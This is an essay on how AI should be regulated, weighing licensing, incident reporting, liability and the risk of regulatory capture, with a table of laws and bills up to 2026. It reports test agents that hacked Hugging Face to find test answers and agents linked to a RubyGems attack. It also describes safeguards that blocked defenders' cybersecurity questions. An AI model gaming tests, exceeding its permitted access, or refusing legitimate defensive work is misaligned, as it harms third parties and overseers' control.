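| Licensing | A standard that suits every use is hard to write | Agencies must supervise and enforce | It may reduce competition and strengthen established companies |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors must stay independent | It may work but cost a lot |

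They criticized licensing most harshly. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, warns that licensing would require a dedicated agency, criteria for who may apply and testing standards, which would take months if not years to establish. At worst, licensing could make the public less safe by shutting poorer groups out of useful safety research. A new agency would also have to work around at least eight others that already regulate some AI products, and it would struggle to hire, since fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022.

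The group, which had worked out the mismatch argument in the most detail, still wanted governments to act. It thought officials first had to learn what the risks were, and it supported reporting of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight. Outside audits were also one of the three things Altman had asked for.

### Compliance in place of safety work

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, 1a3orn (2023) uses a set of short stories about an imaginary federal agency to argue that regulation could make human extinction more likely. The pseudonymous writer posted the stories on LessWrong, a forum where many readers fear that AI could end human life.

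In one of these stories, a safety researcher called Alice worries that her company has not fully explored what its new model can do. But the agency will not approve the model because it has become slightly worse at recognizing people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, which breaks a fairness clause. Her manager agrees that the flaw hardly matters, but he tells her not to say so in an email and orders her to work only on the flaw. Everyone in the story knows that Congress passed the rules before the invention that worries Alice.

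These are invented, and 1a3orn calls them archetypes rather than predictions. But Amodei's complaint about the trivial items in Anthropic's own safety policy is some real evidence for the pattern.

In another of the stories, a small team wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The agency turns the team down for the third time while approving huge training runs at the leading laboratories and defense contractors. Its forms suit requests from large organizations, which it has known for years. A character explains that the agency was created by a coalition whose members wanted incompatible things, so nobody should expect it to pursue its stated goal.

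Companies can also find ways around a rule. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another forum post, predicts that companies would pass off a more dangerous model as a slightly better version of the old one to avoid certifying it again, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a precedent. This seems a real danger with software, because developers update their models often and choose the version numbers themselves. A regulator would therefore need its own test for when a model counts as new.

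A bad rule may also stay in force long after people have noticed that it is bad. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, attributes this to ossification. American agencies have had to follow more and more procedures before they can change a rule, and each change invites lawsuits, so they change rules as seldom as possible. They rely instead on informal guidance, for which they are less accountable. Dickinson argues that in a field where the product changes every few months, legislators would be committing to rules before it was clear which problems the rules should address.

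*Law Proofing the Future* compares AI to novels, comic books and video games, all of which caused panics that look foolish now. These examples favor its conclusion. The 1938 drug law was also a response to fear of a new product, and few people want to go back to medicines that haven't been tested for toxicity. Dickinson accepts that new laws are sometimes sensible, but legislators have to decide whether a fear justifies a law before they know how things will turn out.

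In the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a later LessWrong post, one reader defended regulation by writing that it often misfires but that a world without it would be in even more danger. This is a good answer to the complaint that rules are clumsy, if one expects disaster without them. But even somebody who is sure that disaster is coming should not want a rule that makes it more likely, as in the story about Alice, where the rule takes the one worried researcher off the problem that worries her.

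### Models that a regulator cannot reach

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that even a perfect test that officials kept up to date would apply to too few developers. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, accepts rules about how employers or hospitals use AI. But he thinks no government can control how capable the models become around the world.

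Koonin mainly compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and enrichment plants or reactors, all of which inspectors and satellites can look for. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can at least check whether an order includes part of a dangerous virus. He thinks inspectors have nothing comparable to look for with AI. From outside, a data center that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds.

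Governments would also have strong reasons to cheat. Koonin points to climate agreements, whose signatories have repeatedly missed their targets because cutting emissions costs them money immediately while the benefits go to everyone. Members of an AI treaty would also have to give up military power. Democracies would mostly comply, and do so publicly, while authoritarian states could pretend to comply. He also doubts that voters would support restraint for long, since they would be giving up better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development. He concludes that attempts at comprehensive control make AI seem safer without making it safer.

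Koonin goes too far when he writes that a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account. Those are enough to run a published model or train a modest one, but training a frontier model takes far more chips and money. His argument is stronger as a claim that others will later build without supervision whatever the leaders build under it.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) argues that because training keeps getting cheaper, a license would give at most a few years' delay before too many people could afford to train a given model for anyone to police them. Anderljung's group made a similar estimate and thought rivals commonly caught up within one or two years. The two sides disagree more about the value of the delay than about its length. Koonin would spend money on protecting power grids and other infrastructure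 and on screening orders for DNA. These defenses take time to build, and he warns that AI may soon design dangerous sequences that the screening databases do not recognize. A delay of a few years could therefore be valuable, but only if governments used it for this work.

Leading companies can also create danger. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which began as a critical review of the Anderljung paper, Howard (2023) argued that developing a model cannot hurt anybody because a model is a mathematical function that only calculates numbers. He concluded that governments should regulate use. In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased research model on its ability to exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the model's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to look for answers to the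 test. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but OpenAI had not sold the model to anyone, and rules about banks, hospitals or consumer products would not have applied.

The same incident also gives some support to Howard's view that society is safer when defenders have full access to powerful models. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face could not analyze the attack with Anthropic's models because their safeguards blocked broad questions about cybersecurity. Hugging Face used an open model called GLM instead.

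Despite his doubts, Koonin wants leading American laboratories to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents and show the records to a government body in confidence. He also sees merit in supervision like that of bank examiners, including the power to require fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. He rejects approval before release and warns that even record-keeping can become theater. His proposal is still close to a compulsory audit, and he expects it to make American developers more accountable without controlling anybody else.

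### How a rule can protect a company

Economists had a theory of how regulation entrenches established companies long before anyone proposed to license AI. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) treats regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. Industries want things only a government can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices, limits on new competitors and rules that hold back substitute products. Politicians want votes and money. Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. People now often cite him for the phrase "regulatory capture", although he never used it in the article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

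The public tends to lose fights over regulation because each person has little at stake. Suppose a rule brings ten companies $100 million each and costs 200 million consumers $10 each. The rule is bad for the country, since consumers lose $2 billion and the companies gain only $1 billion. But each company will hire lobbyists to secure its $100 million, while hardly any consumer will write a letter over $10.

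Stigler's theory has a well-known weakness. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago center named after him, observes that it explains poorly why regulation begins, because industries have opposed new rules too often for anyone to believe they asked for them. The theory better explains what happens once a regulator exists. Altman and Amodei's requests for rules fit the theory, but it gives more reason to worry about a licensing agency that has operated for years than about the motives of the people who proposed it.

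Established companies can gain from regulation in three ways, and the simplest is through fixed costs. Suppose the tests, reports and lawyers that a license requires cost $20 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. An established company can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs, if keeping out new rivals adds more to its profits than compliance takes away. Exempting developers below a threshold only postpones the cost for a start-up that wants to reach the frontier. The $20 million figure is hypothetical, and the actual costs would have to be measured.

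Companies can also influence the text of the rules. Officials who do not understand a technology ask the people who do, and with frontier AI most of those people work for a few developers. Stanford HAI describes legislators' dependence on such experts as a danger in itself. Even honest advice can favor a company. It can recommend the tests its staff already run, and if regulators adopt them, rivals that use different methods have to change. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake, a policy expert at Stanford, who asked her readers to imagine the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complex for lawmakers and that banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

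A third way regulation can protect leading companies is by controlling entry, so that newcomers need permission to compete. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. A start-up can borrow money to pay for tests, but it can't make an agency answer its application. Howard thought that if AI became as powerful as its developers predicted, a board that decided who could build it might become the most powerful group in the world.

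### What concentration would do

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that concentration would create its own dangers. They borrow the idea of a monoculture from computer security, where it means that everyone depends on the same software. If thousands of products use one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack all of them. Ordinary mistakes can also repeat across every product that uses the model. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects a good applicant 20 percent of the time, and she applies to five employers. If the employers use unrelated programs, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in five.

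They also fear that a few developers would decide what people can say to a chatbot and influence the opinions of millions of users. Licensed companies could dismiss outside critics as ignorant of the technology, which would make bad rules harder to correct.

All of these problems can arise without licensing, however. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that thousands of products already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023, when anyone could legally build a competitor. To count this concentration against licensing, critics would have to show how much licensing would add to it.

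Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is useful but impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make such a computer or pen. A developer that had to guarantee safety would therefore have to keep the model on its own servers and give the public only a narrow, filtered service, while its own staff still had the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, everyone who wanted money or power would try to get the full version too, by stealing it, training their own or taking over the organizations that had it. Howard fears that the public, left with the filtered service, would then face companies, governments and criminals with much more capable AI.

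Howard thinks licensing would lead to disaster only if AI turns out to be as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear. If progress in AI stalls, he writes, licensing would be unnecessary and might let companies capture a fairly valuable market, which society could live with. So he argues against licensing from its supporters' own assumption.

But Howard's alternative depends on defenders gaining at least as much from open access as attackers do. He argues that most people are not bad and would use the models to create and protect. That may be enough in cybersecurity, where one good engineer can write a fix for everybody. It may not be enough against an engineered virus, because a single attacker can start an epidemic and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Howard admits that securing all the machines that print DNA would be a big job, but he thinks restricting the world's computers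 would be a bigger one.

### The charge in 2026

By September 2026 the accusation had moved from Altman to Amodei. Amodei had published an essay urging companies and the government to "pace the frontier," or slow the development of the most capable models, and Altman agreed with him. David Sacks, who chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied on X on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) printed in full.

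Sacks told both men to go ahead and slow down. He said Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on frontier AI by any reasonable measure, so they set the pace and did not need anyone's permission. If they insisted on regulation first, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture." He objected to suspending antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, to an approval process that would replace product liability, and to evaluators who would police competitors that were not at the frontier. He also thought the companies had selfish reasons to be careful, since a cyberattack using their products could lead to enormous lawsuits.

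Sacks's challenge assumes that the leaders can slow down without others overtaking them, which Amodei disputes. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic did delay a training run on its own. Sacks's claim of a duopoly is also a problem for the theory that licenses cause concentration, because the United States had no license for frontier models. Koonin notes that the president's executive order of June 2026 explicitly ruled out reading it as authority for one. The two companies therefore did not get their lead from a license, although a license might make a temporary lead permanent. Townhall endorsed Sacks's post and in the same article called AI one of the most competitive sectors in America, which is hard to reconcile with a duopoly.

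The American Conservative argued this more fully in October. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that companies could discuss certain safety matters. The magazine compared this with the 1930s, when the head of General Electric promoted trade associations through which firms with at least 50 employees would keep prices up. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration. The magazine argued that AI companies were losing money in a race where none could be the first to stop spending, and that an agreed slowdown would save them all money. It also alleged that METR, the nonprofit whose researchers had examined Anthropic's data, received part of its funding from an organization whose co-founder now worked at Anthropic and was married to Anthropic's president.

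The point about spending is plausible, because an agreement to slow down is an agreement to compete less, whatever its purpose, and it would save the companies money. The magazine's comparison with railroads is weaker. Railroad cartels wanted published rates so that no member could secretly cut its prices, which hurt customers by keeping prices high. Published safety tests show whether a company has cut its testing, and customers don't benefit from such cuts.

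A slowdown would protect the leaders only if it held back the companies behind them. If the rule applied to the two leaders alone, their rivals would catch up, and Anthropic would have asked for a law that harmed its own business. So the charge that the leaders are acting as a cartel depends on how many of their rivals the limits cover. Amodei wanted regulation to cover all American frontier companies, including those unwilling to cooperate. A cartel would want that, but so would a sincere supporter of regulation, since one reckless company could endanger everyone.

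### Can a rule be both unenforceable and stifling?

Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that nobody could enforce a license and that it would stifle competition. In 2023, Mowshowitz replied that it was very hard for both to be true, because a rule that nobody could enforce would not hold other developers back. He allowed that a rule might harm other efforts, but not by enough.

Rules that stifle competition and also fail are more common than he suggested, because a rule restrains only the people who obey it. Suppose ten organizations could train a dangerous model. Nine are law-abiding companies, three large and six small, and the tenth is a criminal group or a hostile government. If a license costs more than the six small companies can pay, they give up, and lawful competition shrinks from nine developers to three. The tenth organization, the one that most worried the legislators, carries on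 as before.

But the two charges can conflict. The license protects the three large companies only while customers need a lawful supplier. A bank will not buy from an unlicensed developer, but if it can legally download a foreign open-weight model, the three companies have much less protection. If weak enforcement let even ordinary start-ups ignore the license, it would not entrench anyone. Critics who say the license is unenforceable therefore need to specify which developers could evade it.

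A rule that only law-abiding developers follow can still be worth having. Its benefit depends on how much of the total danger those developers cause and how much of their share the rule removes. A rule that halves their share would cut the total by 40 percent if they cause 80 percent of the danger, but by only 5 percent if they cause 10 percent. The attack on Hugging Face came from one of the best-known companies in the industry, which is a reason to think that law-abiding developers' share is not small.

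This calculation leaves out the danger a rule can add elsewhere. In another of 1a3orn's stories, the United States shuts down its AI laboratories out of fear. Researchers move abroad, and within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that the work now happens in countries that care less about safety. Whether a license, which is much milder than a ban, would have a similar effect depends on how easily developers can move.

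### Interested supporters and good rules

Andreessen (2023), an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, gave the AI debate one of its most common comparisons, which the economist Bruce Yandle had introduced forty years earlier. When American states banned the sale of alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from it because they sold alcohol illegally. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Andreessen called the people who spread the moral panic about AI "Baptists" and those who take advantage of it "bootleggers."

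The comparison helps explain how a law finds enough supporters to pass, but it fits licensing badly in one respect. A bootlegger makes money because people evade the ban, so his profits are evidence that it is failing. A licensed AI company would profit from the license only if the government kept unlicensed rivals out, which is at least part of what the rule's sincere supporters wanted.

Andreessen also had a financial interest. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures that TIME cited, and such companies would have found a license expensive. Neither his interest nor Altman's refutes the position he took on licensing, and neither is evidence about the models themselves. A drug company with an approved medicine benefits when the FDA keeps untested competitors off the market, but the untested drugs may still be dangerous.

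A company's interest is still a good reason to distrust claims that outsiders cannot check, such as its account of an unreleased model, and to read closely the clauses its lawyers proposed. That interest can also affect whether a rule works. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had not thought much about how regulatory capture might make that task harder. For example, a regulator that depended on the leading developers might approve a dangerous model because its experts had come from the company that built it. Customers and foreign governments might then trust the approval and stop running their own tests.

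## The case for disclosure, liability and existing agencies instead

Many people who distrust a licensing agency still want developers to answer to the law. They prefer tools that don't require an official to decide in advance whether a model is safe. Some would leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee medicine, lending or hiring. Others want developers to report what goes wrong, or want victims to be able to sue. They disagree most about lawsuits, which some consider the best alternative to licensing and others consider a threat to the whole industry.

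### Leaving uses to existing agencies

Montgomery told the senators in 2023 that existing regulators could do most of the regulating of AI, and Guha's group at Stanford came to a similar view. The agencies that Stanford HAI lists include the FDA, which regulates AI in medical devices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which examines AI in hiring. Officials who have spent their careers on medical devices can ask whether a program that reads X-rays misses tumors, and they don't have to settle how dangerous AI is in general.

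Stanford HAI expects Congress to get results sooner by expanding existing agencies' powers than by creating a new agency. It cites the Department of Homeland Security as a warning, because many people, including some of the department's former officials, say it made coordination between agencies worse.

The agencies would learn a lot about particular products but almost nothing about how a developer trains a model or uses it internally. When they act depends on the field. The FDA reviews many devices before anyone can sell them, while the employment commission mostly investigates after a complaint. The cost to a small firm depends on its customers. A start-up that writes advertising copy may never deal with a regulator, but one that sells to hospitals, lenders and employers could have to deal with three.

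In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball supports punishing illegal uses of AI but thinks this is not enough. He argues that rules meant to prevent harmful uses tend to become paperwork for ordinary businesses, which existing law already punishes if they do harm. Such rules can also put the burden on the wrong people. Suppose criminals use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police must investigate 10,000 cases, while the developer, which might have stopped them all with one change, has little duty to act.

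Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, also wants to regulate AI's effects, but he doubts that existing agencies can do it. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) draws on his experience overseeing more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. By his account, broadcasters gradually shed the public duties that came with their licenses but kept the protection from competitors. Licensing also failed to stop pirate stations, including one the FCC shut down that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expects freely available models to make pirate AI possible too.

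Wheeler prefers the way the FCC treats devices. Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy, gave off a weak radio signal and had to meet an interference standard, but the FCC did not tell its maker how to design it. He wants government, industry and civil society to write comparable standards for the effects of AI, and a new expert agency to enforce them on every provider. In one respect this is harder on small firms than Altman's license, because even a start-up far below the frontier would have to comply. The plan is also more difficult to carry out than the toy example suggests, because engineers can measure a radio signal but nobody has an equivalent instrument for manipulation by a chatbot.

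### Reporting what went wrong

The Stanford group's main tool for learning about the risks is adverse event reporting, which the FDA already uses for drug side effects. If an AI system repeatedly missed a disease, or a chatbot helped someone design a pathogen, the developer would report it to a public office, which would pass the case to the responsible agency or, if there was none, record a gap in the law. Light registration would help the office find other models that might fail in the same way.

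Incident reporting costs little. A firm with no incidents would have almost nothing to file, and the office would need fewer specialists than an agency that tests models. The government would act only after something had gone wrong, though perhaps in time to prevent the same failure elsewhere. Reporting therefore helps with dangers that first cause small accidents, but not if the first serious event is a pandemic.

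A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, to pause signups. Independent researchers later traced it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. If the researchers are right, a prompt public report in May might have alerted Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have made one only if somebody there had known what the agents were doing.

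*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about such incidents and about how well safeguards work. A week later, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington published a framework for a federal law that would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including any loss of control over agents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

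### Suing the developer

A government learns about a danger from reports, but reporting gives the developer little reason to spend money on removing it. Supporters of liability want to provide that reason. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, explained at a panel on AI agents that a victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognized injury (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Under strict liability, the company pays for the injury it caused however careful it was.

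Liability is attractive because nobody in government has to know in advance which models are dangerous or which precautions work. The developer knows more than any official, and having to pay for damage gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Hawley's proposal did not depend on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He said at the September hearing that he did not know whether it did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

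Courts act only after harm, although the fear of a lawsuit can make companies more careful beforehand. Officials may learn little from these lawsuits. Plaintiffs can force a company to hand over documents, but according to Ball, very few cases reach trial. Liability costs a small firm nothing until someone sues it or its insurer raises the premium, and then a single case may put it out of business. Larger companies can also shift the risk to smaller ones by contract. Dickinson Wright, a law firm, describes one major provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

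The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, tries to spare small firms in its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers strictly liable only for catastrophes, defined as more than 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, exempt businesses that build on them, and void contracts that make others cover the developer's losses. The developer of an open-weight model would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by altered copies, even though it could not recall them.

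### When the harm is larger than the company

These catastrophes are also the ones lawsuits deter least, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Victims could collect at most a tenth of their losses. Society's expected loss is $10 billion a year but the company's is only $1 billion, so the company would save money by refusing a $3 billion-a-year safety program that removed the risk entirely.

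The threat of liability also stops growing once the harm passes $100 billion. A $200 billion disaster and a $1 trillion disaster would both bankrupt the company, so the law gives it no reason to keep the first from growing into the second. A developer worth $5 billion with an equally dangerous model has even less to fear, since it could pay only half a percent of a $1 trillion loss. Critics of licensing worry that the rules will burden small developers too heavily, but liability gives those developers too little reason to be careful.

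Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. If the developer had to insure the full $1 trillion, and the insurer judged the risk correctly, the premium would be about $10 billion a year and the $3 billion program would pay for itself. But the insurer would have to be able to pay out $1 trillion. The Future of Life Institute itself argues that one failure could do more damage than any insurer can cover, and its summary of the bill doesn't list a duty to insure.

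The panel that Keith covered discussed a scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents. The act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and share any accident costs above that coverage, but caps what the industry owes. Sharing costs would give each AI developer a reason to care about the others' safety, but taxpayers or victims would bear any costs above the cap.

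Insurers would also have to tell safe developers from dangerous ones without a history of disasters to learn from. If they could not, they would charge every developer about the same, so being careful would not lower premiums, or they might refuse to sell coverage. Ball recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about lawsuits left makers of vaccines and airplanes, and even day-care providers, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get it at all. If the law required insurance to train a frontier model, an insurer that turned down a developer would in effect be denying it a license without any right of appeal.

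Another reply is to let courts impose punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for near misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 small incidents with the same cause happen for every $1 trillion disaster. The $900 billion that victims of the disaster could never collect, divided among those incidents, is $9 billion each. If courts added that much to the damages for each incident, developers would face the full cost of the risk in amounts they could pay.

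But nobody knows the number of incidents per disaster. The right penalty is $90 billion if it is ten and $900 million if it is a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and Ball notes that many states have capped them. For an attack that did $10 million of damage, the developer would then pay perhaps another $90 million in punitive damages, about a hundredth of the $9 billion. Penalties in the billions would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, which are the most useful events for a reporting system.

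### Bills on harm by AI agents

One recent bill includes criminal penalties, and a prison sentence does not depend on how much money a company has. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut announced the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. It would extend the federal law against computer hacking to AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Someone who knowingly ran an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

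Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could protect itself by not testing its agents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing the model's ability to exploit software flaws, so a court would probably spend little time on what the company knew. It would have to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable, and there is little agreement yet on what counts as reasonable. Participants in Keith's panel also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

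Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts followed with a draft bill on 7 October. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are people who neither made nor used the AI system, such as the victims of a break-in.

Both proposals came after broader ones. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when a system harms them. A business that only used the system could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The business would lose that protection if a disaster bankrupted the developer. In March 2026 Senator Marsha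 Blackburn of Tennessee released a draft that also included strict liability and would bar enforcement of contracts that unreasonably limited it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 to push for AI legislation, but thought divided government made the outcome uncertain.

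### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball would instead protect developers from some lawsuits. He thinks they should pay for harm they cause themselves, and his 2025 paper gives the example of a model that escapes from an OpenAI test and defrauds people online. The attack on Hugging Face a year later was a similar case. He objects to making developers pay when customers misuse a model. Victims of a telephone swindle cannot sue the phone company, and Ball expects AI to become as basic as the telephone. He argues that a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable, because intelligence goes into everything people do.

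He also expects judges and juries without expertise to write the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrive. Victims would sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half the money awarded in such lawsuits, compared with 85 percent under a federal program for vaccine injuries.

A developer can train a model to refuse to help a swindler, which a phone company cannot do with a telephone, so the comparison is imperfect. Ball accepts that developers are often in the best position to prevent misuse, and his plan therefore attaches conditions to the protection. A government commission would license private organizations to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose to join one of these organizations, which would audit it every year. While the developer was certified, nobody could sue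 it in tort, the law of wrongful injury, over harm that users did with its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient organization. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission cancel an organization's license if a model it had supervised badly did great harm. All the organization's clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits. But if one organization certified all the leading developers, canceling its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate.

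The plan aims to prevent harm through standards and audits. The private organizations would see most of the information, while the commission would mainly learn how well those organizations did their job. A small firm that could not afford the audits could stay out and pay nothing, but it would then face lawsuits from which its larger competitors were protected. Ball hopes that competition among the private organizations will keep prices down and that some will specialize in start-ups or open-weight models.

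The basic plan would protect a certified developer even after a catastrophe. Ball suggests a variant in which full protection ends at, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and victims could try to prove otherwise. This would allow lawsuits over the largest harms, which a company is least able to pay for.

### What they share with the other two sides

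Ball agrees with supporters of licensing that the gravest dangers will probably appear first at the frontier and that punishing users after each harm is not enough. Some supporters of licensing have also moved toward the Stanford group's view of what governments can do now. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight and adding detailed rules later, because regulators have limited expertise and information.

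Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company confirmed in October 2026, is closer still. It would require tests, public reports, incident reports and outside evaluators, but not a license. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge that there was a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Six weeks later, Amodei asked for stronger powers.

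Wheeler and Ball share the skeptics' fear that requiring approval before release would give somebody too much control over who can compete. Ball worries less about AI companies capturing the regulator than about other groups, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, which could lobby a single agency to slow down products that threatened their work. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to get the Energy Department's approval before deploying an advanced model. Ball called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI," as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reported.

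Hawley introduced that bill in the same week as the AI LEAD Act, so he evidently thinks a country can have both approval and lawsuits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposed both bills, arguing that either would make developers spend time and money on precautions instead of on keeping America's lead in AI.

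## The laws and bills that followed, and what they have shown

By early December 2026 no American law required the license that Altman had asked for in 2023. California, New York and Illinois required disclosure instead. The European Union had gone further by letting its officials inspect a model and restrict its sale. Members of Congress had written stricter bills than any state's, but Congress had passed none of them.

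Most of the American measures apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, a figure that President Biden's administration chose in 2023.

| Measure | Date | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Tell the federal government about training and safety tests | Those of the Defense Production Act | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
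| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, means of shutdown, outside audits | Lawsuits by the attorney general | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; the most advanced must also address large-scale risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
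| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Submit to Energy Department testing before deployment | At least $1 million a day | Not enacted |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, reports on new models, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
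| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Large frontier developers | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Reports for all, audits for large developers, continuous outside assessment for the largest | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
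| White House accord | September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Autumn 2026 | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Tests, public reports, outside evaluators, incident reports | A federal judge could halt a model | Not introduced |

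### From Biden's order to California's disclosure law

Biden's order was closer to registration than to licensing. A developer above the threshold had to inform the government and hand over the results of its safety tests, but it did not need approval. The order lasted less than fifteen months. Mint's opinion article *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* cites the order's revocation as an example of why businesses cannot plan around executive orders.

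In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a stricter bill in California, SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits and allowed the state to sue. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom himself said that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

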